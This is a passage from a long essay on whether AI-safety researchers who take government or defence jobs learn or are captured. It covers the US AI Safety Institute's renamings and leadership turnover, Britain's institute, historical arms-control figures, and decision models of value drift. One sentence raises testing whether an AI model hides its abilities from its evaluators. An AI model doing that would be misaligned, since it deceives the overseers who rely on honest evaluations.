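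There is good reason to take such claims seriously. If an analyst notices that a building on a target list is now a school, the strike doesn't happen and no reporter writes about it, so the public hears only about the mistakes nobody caught. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early reports on the investigation blamed outdated intelligence. The civilian-harm specialists' job included checking who was in a building, and senators asked whether the cuts had contributed. A full team might have caught the mistake, or it might have been looking at a different target that day.

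Comparing the years before and after the cuts doesn't settle how much the program achieved. The Pentagon confirmed that its 2025 campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, while the monitoring group Airwars counted reports of at least 224 civilian deaths, nearly as many as in the previous 23 years of American attacks there. But the campaign was far more intense than most earlier American attacks there, and Hegseth was hostile to restrictive rules of engagement. A better test would compare deaths per strike in commands that kept their specialists and commands that lost them, which the abandoned database might have made possible.

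An official's own claim to have restrained an agency is weak evidence, even if the official is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of insiders who try to restrain an agency prevent something serious. Later, 90% of those who succeeded say they did, and so do 75% of those who didn't, because they remember objecting in a meeting to a plan that was later dropped for other reasons. Hearing the claim should then raise the estimate that an official succeeded from 30% to only about 34%. A dated memo showing that a plan changed in response to the official's objection would be stronger evidence. If 60% of the successful officials could produce one, and only 10% of the others could produce something similar, a memo would raise the estimate from 30% to 72%. Much of this evidence is classified, so the insiders with the best proof may be unable to show it.

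Testimony is also more credible when it comes from people with no wish to flatter the insiders. The DHS spokeswoman complained that the watchdog offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement". She was defending the closures, so she had a reason to exaggerate, but people don't usually complain about an office that has no effect. The commanders who defended the civilian-harm specialists are better witnesses than the specialists themselves, although commanders seldom like losing any staff.

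Insiders can also do harm without realizing it. Thomson recalled that in late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who wanted peace opposed bombing North Vietnam and proposed sending American ground troops to the South instead, as a bargaining chip for an early peace conference. Other officials who wanted peace favored bombing, to force early negotiations. By the end of 1965, the United States was bombing the North and had troops in the South, but there were no negotiations. A planner who had argued for troops could sincerely have believed for months that he was preventing something worse.

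Edgar's record is just as hard to assess. He writes that the watchdogs' work put mass surveillance on a stronger legal basis, which helped the intelligence agencies "weather the storm" in 2013. If the programs had still relied on the president's authority alone, the public might have demanded an end to them. Or the agencies might have run them with fewer safeguards for those seven years, and Snowden might never have leaked anything.

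## What has happened to AI safety people who entered government?

No published study appears to have compared what safety-motivated recruits believed before they took a government job with what they believed some years later. So nobody knows how many became more hawkish about China, how many already were, or how many left because they disagreed with their colleagues. The available evidence is the public record of a few offices that hired such people and of a few individuals who have talked about their time in government. It shows whom governments hired and removed and what the offices published, but seldom what anyone came to believe.

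### Three names in three years

The main American example is a small office that the Commerce Department created under President Biden in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is not an intelligence agency. It relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies. But it has always had a security role, because it tests whether advanced AI models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Biden's former special adviser on AI said companies had asked for this help because the government knew more about biology than they did.

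Some of the first staff came from AI safety research. In April 2024 the department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit to continue it, and written for years about the risk of losing control of AI. In March, press reports citing unnamed sources had said that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment, because they thought Christiano's links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

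The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported that the new name would include "Safety" and that an early draft of the announcement gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators.

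Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes a shift toward "innovation" over "safety". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, presents the new center as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The official wording gives some support to MacKenzie's view. In 2025 the department said the center would be industry's main government contact for testing and collaborative research. NIST's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives almost the same description.

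TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported in late September that President Trump had decided to call all AI "super intelligence". The center's third name followed that decision, so it doesn't seem to reflect a new concern about superhuman machines. By the time of the renaming, the center's staff had lost a good deal of control over who led them and what they could publish.

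### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center, but Burns was out of the job within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at OpenAI had led a study of whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves.

Accounts of the reason differ. According to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow reports that he held the job for four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

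The Post's version is plausible because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". But the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model at the time, so the government's distrust of the company didn't extend to everything it made.

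Neither account gives a conflict of interest as the reason, though that could be a fair reason for an agency to hesitate over such a candidate. The center tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left one of these companies might favor it, or seem to. Governments often handle this by keeping the official out of decisions about the former employer, but that would have been awkward here because Anthropic makes some of the models that most need testing.

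Whatever the reason, Burns left before the job could have changed his outlook. The reports connect his removal to his former employer and don't mention his opinions about AI risk, so a university researcher with the same opinions might have kept the post. The department had presumably read his résumé before choosing him, which suggests that officials disagreed about whether his background was acceptable.

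His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and reports that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November the center still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was also running it. Fall was a former Trump official, so hostility to AI safety people can't explain all of the turnover.

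### Results that outsiders can't read

In June 2026 the center stopped publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

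A safety researcher there could therefore still do most of the work they had joined to do. Suppose they find that a new model can guide a beginner through the hardest step in making a dangerous virus. If the center publishes the result, biologists can object that the test was too easy, and the company has to respond in front of its customers. If the result goes only to the White House, an official there can decide it is exaggerated, and the researcher may never learn whether anyone acted on it. Margo Schlanger thought that internal watchdogs get much of their influence from outsiders, and outsiders now have less information to use.

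Some results should stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model finds flaws in software could help an attacker do the same. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the order to stop seems to have covered everything, including evaluations of Chinese models that the center had published to warn American businesses.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, used those Chinese evaluations to defend the center. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his June 30 letter asking the White House to let the center publish as far as possible. He argued that open research keeps American developers competitive, and that the center had exposed serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Budd hardly mentioned whether people could lose control of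 AI. The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists had won over commanders with a similar appeal to national advantage.

The White House also took a larger role in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it around April. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quoted two unnamed former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

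Critics fear that the White House will soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Defenders think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Both sides could be right, because an office can gain access to important meetings while losing the freedom to contradict the people who invited it. Some members of Congress want to make the center permanent by law. That would help, but legal protection was not enough for the civil rights office at Homeland Security.

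### Testing moves toward the intelligence agencies

Trump signed the executive order behind the pause, number 14409, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the order works. Agencies develop a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, but developers can refuse.

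The NSA director decides about each model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, the nonprofit that places fellows in federal offices. NIST, the center's parent, only has to be consulted. A second document, a presidential memorandum on AI for national security agencies, doesn't mention the Commerce Department. Horizon called the center's future uncertain, but noted that it already worked with the NSA's AI Security Center on evaluations. OpenAI and others in industry wanted a civilian agency to keep the main role.

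The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. The difference affects which tests get done. A test of whether a model can break into a bank's network clearly falls under the order, but it is less clear where Ellen, the hypothetical researcher in the defense AI office, would fit a test of whether a model hides its abilities from its evaluators.

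Ellen could find some support for more tests in the memorandum, which Trump signed three days after the order. In it, he tells national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The defense secretary had told the department in January that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, but Ellen could now cite a later document from the president. However, Trump also tells agencies in the memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

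The order also changes what recruits must accept to do this work. In 2024, someone who wanted to test new AI models for the government could join a civilian office that published its findings. Two years later, more of the influential testing is classified, and the head of an intelligence agency decides what the results mean. A researcher who did not want to work in intelligence might end up applying for a security clearance because the job they wanted had moved there.

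Not everyone who worries about AI risk regrets this. Staff at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the order, and one statement described advanced AI as a national security challenge and the classified tests as an important step. A recruit from IAPS would arrive with that view, as critics of the field's arms-race talk would expect. The view may also be correct, since a model that can hack into power stations is a security problem.

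In October the president gave the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force led by Clayton that will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that the group has 120 days to analyze AI's risks as well as its opportunities. Clayton, whose main job is to watch foreign adversaries, will oversee that analysis.

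### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Three weeks before the task force began, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Several leading figures in AI had just called for slower development.

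Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, writes that the administration acted because it feared falling behind China and worried that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Effective altruism was also a convenient opponent because 70% of its members placed themselves on the left in a 2024 survey, and many work at the AI companies whose warnings the administration was rejecting.

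The attacks make a Pentagon career harder for people with public ties to the movement, even before colleagues can influence their views. Some will decide not to apply. Others may apply but say less about their past, and a few who already work there may drop old friends from their social media or stop using words like "alignment". An outsider who noticed this might conclude that the agency had changed their views.

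Pretending could still have real effects, because officials who hide their ties to the movement may let those ties lapse. Or the hostility could have the opposite effect, since people whose employer calls their beliefs un-American have an obvious reason to be on guard.

Nobody has published figures on how many people withdrew applications or resigned because of the attacks. If a 2028 survey finds almost no effective altruists among the Pentagon's AI staff, that could be partly because some were wary of identifying themselves, as well as because of selection and attrition.

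The government still says it needs AI experts. In June, Horizon launched a fellowship to move them into federal offices quickly, and said the following six months might be among the best times to join. Horizon has an interest in saying this because it recruits fellows. But the memorandum on national security also calls for a reserve of vetted outside experts that agencies can use, which suggests the shortage is real. An agency might well keep hiring people who worry about AI risk as long as they don't describe themselves that way.

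### Britain changes one word

The United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute inside its science and technology ministry in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and closer ties to defense scientists.

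The institute kept working on the risk of losing control of AI. Its 2025 research agenda covered how to align models and how to keep control of ones that might work against their users. That July the institute launched an international fund for alignment research, initially worth about £15 million. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stayed on as chief scientist. Ian Hogarth, whose 2023 essay called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like" AI, remained chair.

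The new name changed little for researchers who had joined to prevent a catastrophe. Their subject fit under "security", and the label may have protected it from politicians who associated "safety" with policing speech. But a colleague who had joined to study whether AI systems discriminate in hiring would have seen the institute turn away from that work.

Britain and the United States renamed their institutes in similar ways in the same year, with different results. The British institute kept its senior safety researchers and its far larger budget, and it continued to publish. A year after its renaming, the American center lost two directors and its public reports within four months. A recruit choosing between such offices would learn more from who controls publication than from the office's name.

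### The adviser who wanted to go further

Ben Buchanan gives the fullest first-person account. He worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, first on technology and national security and later as special adviser on AI. He is an imperfect example of a safety-motivated recruit because, before he joined, he studied cyber operations and international affairs, and his public writing was largely about competition between states. He also told ChinaTalk that he had never worked in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

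Buchanan was already a hawk about chips when he joined the White House. In the summer of 2020, he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power in its competition with China. He and a small group of colleagues then spent 2021 and 2022 getting controls on chip exports into place. He said that the ideas he brought with him "have come true", namely that AI would matter greatly for national security and that progress would depend on computing power.

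Buchanan says he learned how the government works. He had imagined that somebody, perhaps the president, makes a decision and then it happens. In one meeting a colleague told him that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the others were dealing with practice. By the end he knew how to run a meeting and build a coalition of agencies. He also came to think that some of the delay was justified, since cutting a huge country off from an important technology shouldn't be easy.

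Buchanan left wishing he had done more on China. He called his view "always maximalist" and said he would have restricted advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment sooner. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that sales of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan took this as a reason for stronger controls. He may be right, because the first rules had gaps that buyers could use. But the increase could also mean that the controls don't work well, and Buchanan gave no indication in the interview of what result would have made him doubt them.

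Progress in AI since 2021 has strongly supported Buchanan's belief about computing power. It is much weaker evidence that restricting China's chips makes a catastrophe less likely, which is what a safety-motivated recruit would most want to know. Buchanan said that a lead only gives a country time and is useless if the country wastes it. He wanted to use that time partly to get new AI models into military and intelligence work faster. He compared the danger of wasting a lead to the history of the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany later used to overrun Europe.

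Buchanan also still defended the government's safety measures. The Biden administration had required companies to hand over the results of their safety tests, and he thought this did some good with very little burden. One chief executive had estimated that it took one employee about a day per year. Buchanan now advises Anthropic and other companies, as he disclosed, so he has some reason to speak well of light rules. Still, after four years close to the center of American security policy, he evidently didn't think safety testing was a distraction from competing with China.

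The Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*, an event announcement from Harvard, asks whether "race" is the right way to think about the AI competition. In the interview, Buchanan described three parts to it: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them in national security. Reducing accident risk isn't one of the three, though he called managing such risks a core purpose of government. This ordering resembles the hierarchical drift that Marisa Jurczyk described, but he may always have believed it. Without a similar interview from 2019, nobody can say that his views changed.

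### What the public record can catch

Most of the documented cases involve a change in the mission or in who was allowed to carry it out. The government removed Burns before he could do the job. It kept the American center's testing but stopped its publishing, and gave decisions about cyber risk to the NSA. The British institute is the best example of safety researchers keeping their influence, though doing so meant dropping some subjects that mattered more to other people. There is no well-documented case of someone who joined a national security agency to reduce AI risk and came to think like the agency.

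That absence is weak evidence that people don't come to think like the agency. Firings make the news within days, but someone who slowly changes their mind about China has no reason to announce it and may not have noticed. The people most exposed to an agency's outlook are also the least free to talk. Even the two former officials who described the center's new reporting line spoke only anonymously, to protect staff who were still there. If ten safety researchers had joined the NSA in 2024 and half of them now saw AI mainly as a contest with China, the public record would probably look the same as it does today.

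Trump canceled the order that required safety-test reporting on his first day back in office. The chip controls that Buchanan worked on fared better. Trump loosened some of them, but Buchanan thinks both parties increasingly accept the basic idea, and some members of Congress are still pressing for stricter ones. An official who watched both would reasonably conclude that a safety measure is more likely to survive if it also hurts a rival. They might then start proposing measures of that kind and set the others aside, without changing their view of what is most dangerous.

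## When is a change of mind learning, and when is it capture?

In an online discussion of value drift, a former Google employee recalled watching coworkers, including some they otherwise respected, move toward the company's values, or at least toward loyalty to it. The employee expected to change in the same way and left partly to avoid it. Another participant pointed out that religious people sometimes avoid nonreligious people for the same reason.

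The discussion began with examples of drift, such as someone who planned to practice environmental law and ended up in corporate law. The person who gave these examples had also stopped caring about God's will after learning things that suggested God didn't exist, but considered that an improvement. Somebody asked why the other changes couldn't be improvements too. People who change in this way feel they have found the truth, even when everyone else sees drift. The Google employees, for example, might have said they now understood why the company worked as it did.

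### What outsiders can get wrong

Herbert York, a physicist who ran a nuclear weapons laboratory and later negotiated for a ban on nuclear tests, knew people on both sides of the debate over testing. In *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 18, 2004*, he said that his friends in the peace movement often thought the people who wanted more tests were ill informed or evil. York thought they were ordinary people whose "experiences and responsibilities and friends and colleagues and information" had led them to their views. His list mixes good reasons to change one's mind, such as information, with bad ones, such as a colleague's approval.

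York also thought these officials were partly right. No world government protects countries from each other and some leaders are dangerous, so people responsible for security have to plan for the worst. But he thought they then exaggerated.

Outsiders can also misjudge how much they know about a rival. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament at the Pugwash conferences, but York said that the Soviet participants never included anyone with current contacts in the weapons program. When he later negotiated with the Soviet Union officially, he faced a different group, apart from a KGB man who attended both. An AI researcher with many thoughtful Chinese colleagues may likewise know nothing about the people who run China's military AI programs. Insiders had a blind spot too, since most American weapons designers had no chance to talk to their Soviet counterparts until a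 joint experiment in 1988. Many then discovered that the Soviet designers were much like themselves.

Sometimes the agencies' suspicions are correct. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a secret biological weapons facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading outside expert, found their account plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team there that found most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military facility. A recruit who came to share the agencies' suspicion in the 1980s would have been right, even if friends outside the agencies saw the change of mind as capture.

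### Two weapons builders who turned to arms control

Inside knowledge can also lead people toward restraint. Herb York became the first director of the Livermore laboratory in 1952. He moved to the Pentagon in 1958 and later oversaw research and engineering there. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, the armed services were building six types of missile when York thought three would do. The Air Force also wanted two new strategic bombers, one nuclear-powered, although the B-52 was good enough.

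York later wrote that he came to see nuclear weapons differently after he left Livermore. President Eisenhower and the president's other science advisers influenced him, and he hinted that he was also reacting against Edward Teller, his hawkish colleague at Livermore. A summary of his memoir, *Making weapons, talking peace*, says that a heart attack and the change of administration led him back to the University of California in 1961. He became a public advocate of arms control, and argued that the country was becoming less secure even as its military power grew.

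The chemist George Kistiakowsky had more reason than most to distrust the Soviet Union. He came from Kiev and fought against the Bolsheviks in the Russian civil war, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *An A-bomb inventor who campaigns for arm control*. At Los Alamos he led the work on the atomic bomb's explosives. About a month before he died, he told The Harvard Crimson that he had been so focused on the technology that he didn't think about politics at all (*Military Hardware Should Not Be Our Policy*, 1982).

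Kistiakowsky began working full time in the White House in 1958 and became Eisenhower's science adviser the next year. He told the interviewer that he watched cabinet members make important decisions on subjects they knew nothing about. He also saw the military's "insatiable demands for dollars and weapons", and Eisenhower's fear of what they might do to American democracy. These experiences turned him against the views he had held while building weapons. In the 1960s he worked part time on an effort to de-escalate the Vietnam War, which he believed the military sabotaged. He cut his ties to the Pentagon in 1967 and 1968, and later chaired the Council for a Livable World, the arms control group that Leo Szilard founded.

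Both men had inside knowledge that protesters lacked. They knew enough about weapons to recognize an unnecessary one, and they saw how officials chose them. They had also worked in Washington during the "missile gap" scare, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Kistiakowsky said he had told people at every opportunity that the Soviet Union was a poor country and technically well behind.

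But Teller knew at least as much about nuclear weapons and remained a lifelong advocate of them, so the knowledge alone doesn't explain the change. A move toward restraint also doesn't show that someone's judgment has improved or that they have an open mind. In 1981 Kistiakowsky was "pretty sure" that some country would use nuclear weapons in anger within 20 years, and none did. According to the Monitor, he also sometimes called his hawkish opponents "subhuman".

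### Four tests

Four questions help separate learning from capture. Would the evidence persuade an informed outsider? Has the person also moved away from the agency's view on anything? Did the change follow new evidence or a new role? Does the person still hold the new view after leaving the agency?

*Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970) is a good example of an argument that outsiders could check. Supporters of a missile defense system had said that the Soviet Union's new five-megaton multiple warheads made sense only for destroying American missiles in their silos, and might point to a surprise attack. They considered America's own multiple warheads harmless because each had at most a twenty-fifth of that power.

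York replied that accuracy matters far more than power. A warhead that lands three times closer to a silo can be 25 times weaker and still have the same chance of destroying it. Missile accuracy, relative to range, had improved about 400-fold in 25 years. A cautious Soviet planner would therefore have to assume that American warheads would soon threaten Soviet silos, and would react as fearfully as the Americans had. The true accuracy of American missiles was secret, so York used a figure from the previous year's public debate, and people without a clearance could follow the argument and look for mistakes in it.

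A recruit whose evidence is classified can't do this, but can still imagine showing all of it to a well-informed skeptic. The skeptic would have to see the reassuring evidence too, because eight alarming reports alone would mislead almost anyone. The recruit should also imagine a skeptic whose instincts differ from their own, since instincts affect how people interpret the same evidence. In another interview, for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, York recalled hearing that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had said "We will bury you." York took this almost at once as a metaphor for outliving the West, while others thought it revealed a plot. York admitted that he was the kind of person who would believe the harmless explanation.

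Someone who is learning should also sometimes decide that the agency is wrong. Timothy Edgar came to think better of the spies' respect for rules but worse of their programs. York disagreed with both sides of the debate over nuclear testing. In 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown asked him about a letter from two weapons experts saying the country could maintain its nuclear stockpile without testing. York replied that they were right technically, but that the defense establishment couldn't cope with the uncertainty and would eventually demand new tests. He also criticized doves for refusing to let the laboratories design sturdier bombs that could have ended the argument about reliability.

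Agreeing with the agency about everything is suspicious even if the agency is usually right. Suppose a recruit arrives disagreeing with the agency on ten unrelated questions, and the agency has an 80% chance of being right about each. Someone who always reached the correct answer would end up agreeing on all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The calculation fails if the questions are connected. A recruit who learns that China has been breaking an agreement might reasonably change their mind about ten policies at once. Remaining disagreements are also evidence against capture only if they are about something important, because a recruit who still complains about the travel rules could have been captured on everything else.

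Timing can help show whether a change followed evidence or a new role. If a recruit starts to favor faster deployment a month after taking charge of the delivery schedule, having read nothing new, the job is the likelier cause. A physicist's recollection published by SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, describes how scientists helped Eisenhower prepare for talks with the Soviet Union on halting nuclear tests. They took on the work because the president asked them to, and it turned many of them from weapons builders into people trying to stop the arms race. Judged by its timing, their change looks suspicious too, because they might have been adopting the outlook of a new boss.

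But a new role often brings new evidence. York could see the services' competing projects far better from the Pentagon than from Livermore. The dates may also be unclear. According to Arms Control Wonk, York advised Eisenhower to accept a Soviet offer to suspend tests in March 1958, early in his time in Washington. In *Reflections on a Career in Physics*, York (2003) recalled holding back when the other science advisers judged a test ban to be in the country's interest. The two accounts may refer to different occasions, or York may have misremembered after 45 years.

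Kistiakowsky kept his views after his White House job and Eisenhower's presidency ended. He thought Kennedy was less interested in arms control, so he probably wasn't just pleasing a boss. But a belief can last for reasons other than being true. Argentine conscripts were still more accepting of military coups decades after their service, and it is hard to see what the army could have taught them to justify this. Kistiakowsky also spent his later years among people who agreed with him. Magraw (2009), in *Herbert York (1921-2009)*, recalls York's view that supporters of the arms race got much of their self-esteem from serving a cause they considered almost holy. The same could be true of people who campaign against nuclear weapons or dangerous AI.

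A view that fades soon after someone leaves is more revealing. The Kansas medical students' cynicism faded as they approached graduation, which suggests that it came from their situation. But a former official who drops the agency's views after going back to old friends may be giving in to a different group's pressure.

### When the new values do the judging

These tests work better for beliefs than for values, because no evidence can show that it is a mistake to care less about people in Shanghai than about people in Chicago.

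In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices change the values we would use to judge them. People often make big decisions by imagining what each option would be like and choosing the one they would value most. Paul thinks this fails for experiences such as becoming a parent or going to war, because people can't know beforehand what these are like and the experience may change what they care about.

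In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) uses the example of becoming a vampire to explain why asking people who have already made the choice doesn't solve the problem. If all vampires are delighted with their lives, that may be only because becoming a vampire makes people want to be one. Patients may seem content after a lobotomy, but that isn't a good reason to have one. Similarly, if a recruit is glad ten years later to have outgrown their old concerns, that doesn't show the change was good.

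Bykvist (2015), in a review also titled *Transformative Experience*, replies that people can choose sensibly without knowing what an experience will be like. They can use evidence about how it affected others. They can also refuse to become a vampire because they think it is wrong, a kind of reason that Paul deliberately sets aside. This seems a good answer for safety-motivated recruits, who join the Pentagon to reduce AI risk rather than for the experience. But Bykvist agrees that a change in someone's deepest values is a real problem.

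Villiger (2024) writes in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that under the standard theory of rational choice, people should judge by the values they have when they choose. A recruit who now cares equally about Shanghai and Chicago should then regard it as a loss to stop doing so, however happy they would be afterward. Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes also giving some weight to people's past and possible future values.

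Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruit has an even chance of keeping their values after joining. They rate joining and staying the same at +6, joining and changing at −10, and staying out at 0. By their present values, joining is worth −2 on average, so they should stay out. But their changed self would rate joining and changing at +10. If that self's opinion gets 30% of the weight, that outcome is worth −4, and joining is worth +1 on average. The decision therefore depends on how much weight to give a possible future self whose opinions the agency would have helped to form.

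A recruit's original values don't deserve special authority just because they came first, since friends, teachers and perhaps the AI safety community helped form them too. Randell's example of a new teacher suggests judging a change of mind by the standards of the job instead. The teacher works with jaded colleagues and may come to understand why they gave up on their students, which is a kind of learning. But the teacher may also come to care more about being accepted by those colleagues than about teaching well, which is a loss by the standards of the job as well as by those the teacher started with.

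### What a recruit owes the agency

The recruit's original aims may not have been legitimate, though people who worry about value drift usually assume they were. Voters elect governments to decide defense policy, and career officials are supposed to carry out lawful policies whichever party is in power. Britain's civil service code requires officials to serve ministers impartially. Someone who takes a post to steer policy toward a private goal is open to criticism even if the goal is admirable.

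Recruits can test this by imagining the opposite case. Suppose someone who wants AI companies to move as fast as possible joins a government testing center to make its tests easier to pass. People in AI safety would call that infiltration, even if the person sincerely believed that fast progress saves lives.

The criticism is weaker if the recruit is open about their aims. Agencies hire people for their concerns as well as their skills, as the intelligence community did when it hired a lawyer from the ACLU. An official can propose a test, object in a meeting, put the objection in writing, report a serious danger through legal channels or resign, all without deceiving anyone. But if Ellen, the researcher in the defense AI office, withheld a favorable test result because she opposes military AI, she would be overruling people who answer to voters, and her colleagues would have good reason not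 to trust her next warning. The criticism also still applies to recruits who hide their aims because the Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism have made openness riskier.

The rules protect the public from officials who feel that the stakes justify breaking them, whether those officials fear a catastrophe or defeat by China. A better objection to the rules than high stakes is that voters can't approve or reject a program they have never heard of. That gives an official a reason to tell Congress about a dangerous secret program through the channels the law provides, though not to undermine it quietly.

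Impartial service also affects what should count as capture. When President Carter's White House chose York to negotiate a test ban, York's 1977 letter had already made supporters of the ban, including Kistiakowsky, uneasy. York thought the ban was a good idea but, in his more sober moments, never believed he could get one. He decided that if Carter wanted it, he would try. He was doing the job an elected president had given him, though an outsider who knew his doubts might have thought he had given in to his employer.

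Advisers can't always leave political judgments to politicians. When York told Eisenhower's other science advisers that scientists shouldn't decide whether a test ban was in the national interest, the answer was, "You're all we've got."

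## How should someone weigh the risk before joining, and what reduces it?

The tests for telling learning from capture work only after someone has changed. A person with a job offer has to estimate beforehand how likely a bad change is and how much harm it would cause. A simple model can show how much the decision depends on these estimates, but it can't supply them.

Let B be the good a recruit does if they keep their aims, compared with whoever would otherwise have the post. Let H be the harm they do, by the same comparison, if they lose those aims, and let d be the chance that they lose them. Becoming more hawkish because the evidence supports it doesn't count as losing those aims. The expected value of joining is (1 − d) × B − d × H, which is positive when d is below B/(B + H). If the possible harm is as large as the possible good, joining does more good than harm on average when the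 chance of loss is below 50%. If the harm is three times as large, the chance has to be below 25%.

Suppose, with an invented figure, that a recruit has an 8% chance of losing their aims each year. The chance of losing them within six years is 1 − 0.92⁶, or about 39%, and within ten years it is about 57%. Suppose also that the harm a recruit does after losing their aims (H) equals the benefit they bring if they keep them (B), and that their influence depends on one big decision. If the decision comes after six years, joining is worth about a fifth of B on average. The average benefit falls to zero if the decision comes after a little over eight years, and by ten years joining does more harm than good on average.

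Other assumptions give very different answers. The table shows the most years that can pass before the big decision for joining to still be worthwhile.

| Yearly chance of loss | Harm is half the good | Harm equals the good | Harm is three times the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36.1 | 22.8 | 9.4 |
| 8% | 13.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 6.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Joey Savoie's figures for effective altruists imply a rate of about 15% a year, and Benjamin Todd's most favorable estimate implies about 2%. But both measure involvement in altruism, not agreement with an employer.

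### Influence usually comes late

80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Long delays are also a problem in altruistic careers generally, according to *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, a post written for effective altruists. People probably do their most valuable work in their forties, but if drift is common, many will have lost interest long before then. The post recommends discounting long-term plans by the chance of never carrying them out. It also points out that people will have more skills and resources later, so planning only for the short term has a drawback too.

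Promotion doesn't solve the problem, because a senior official can do more harm as well as more good. Suppose a recruit's influence grows steadily to ten times its first-year level by the tenth year, and H always equals B. If the chance of losing their original aims is 8% a year, the expected net benefit is largest in the fourth year and turns negative in the ninth. The recruit should therefore leave after eight years, but by then there is about an even chance that they have lost the aims that would make them want to leave.

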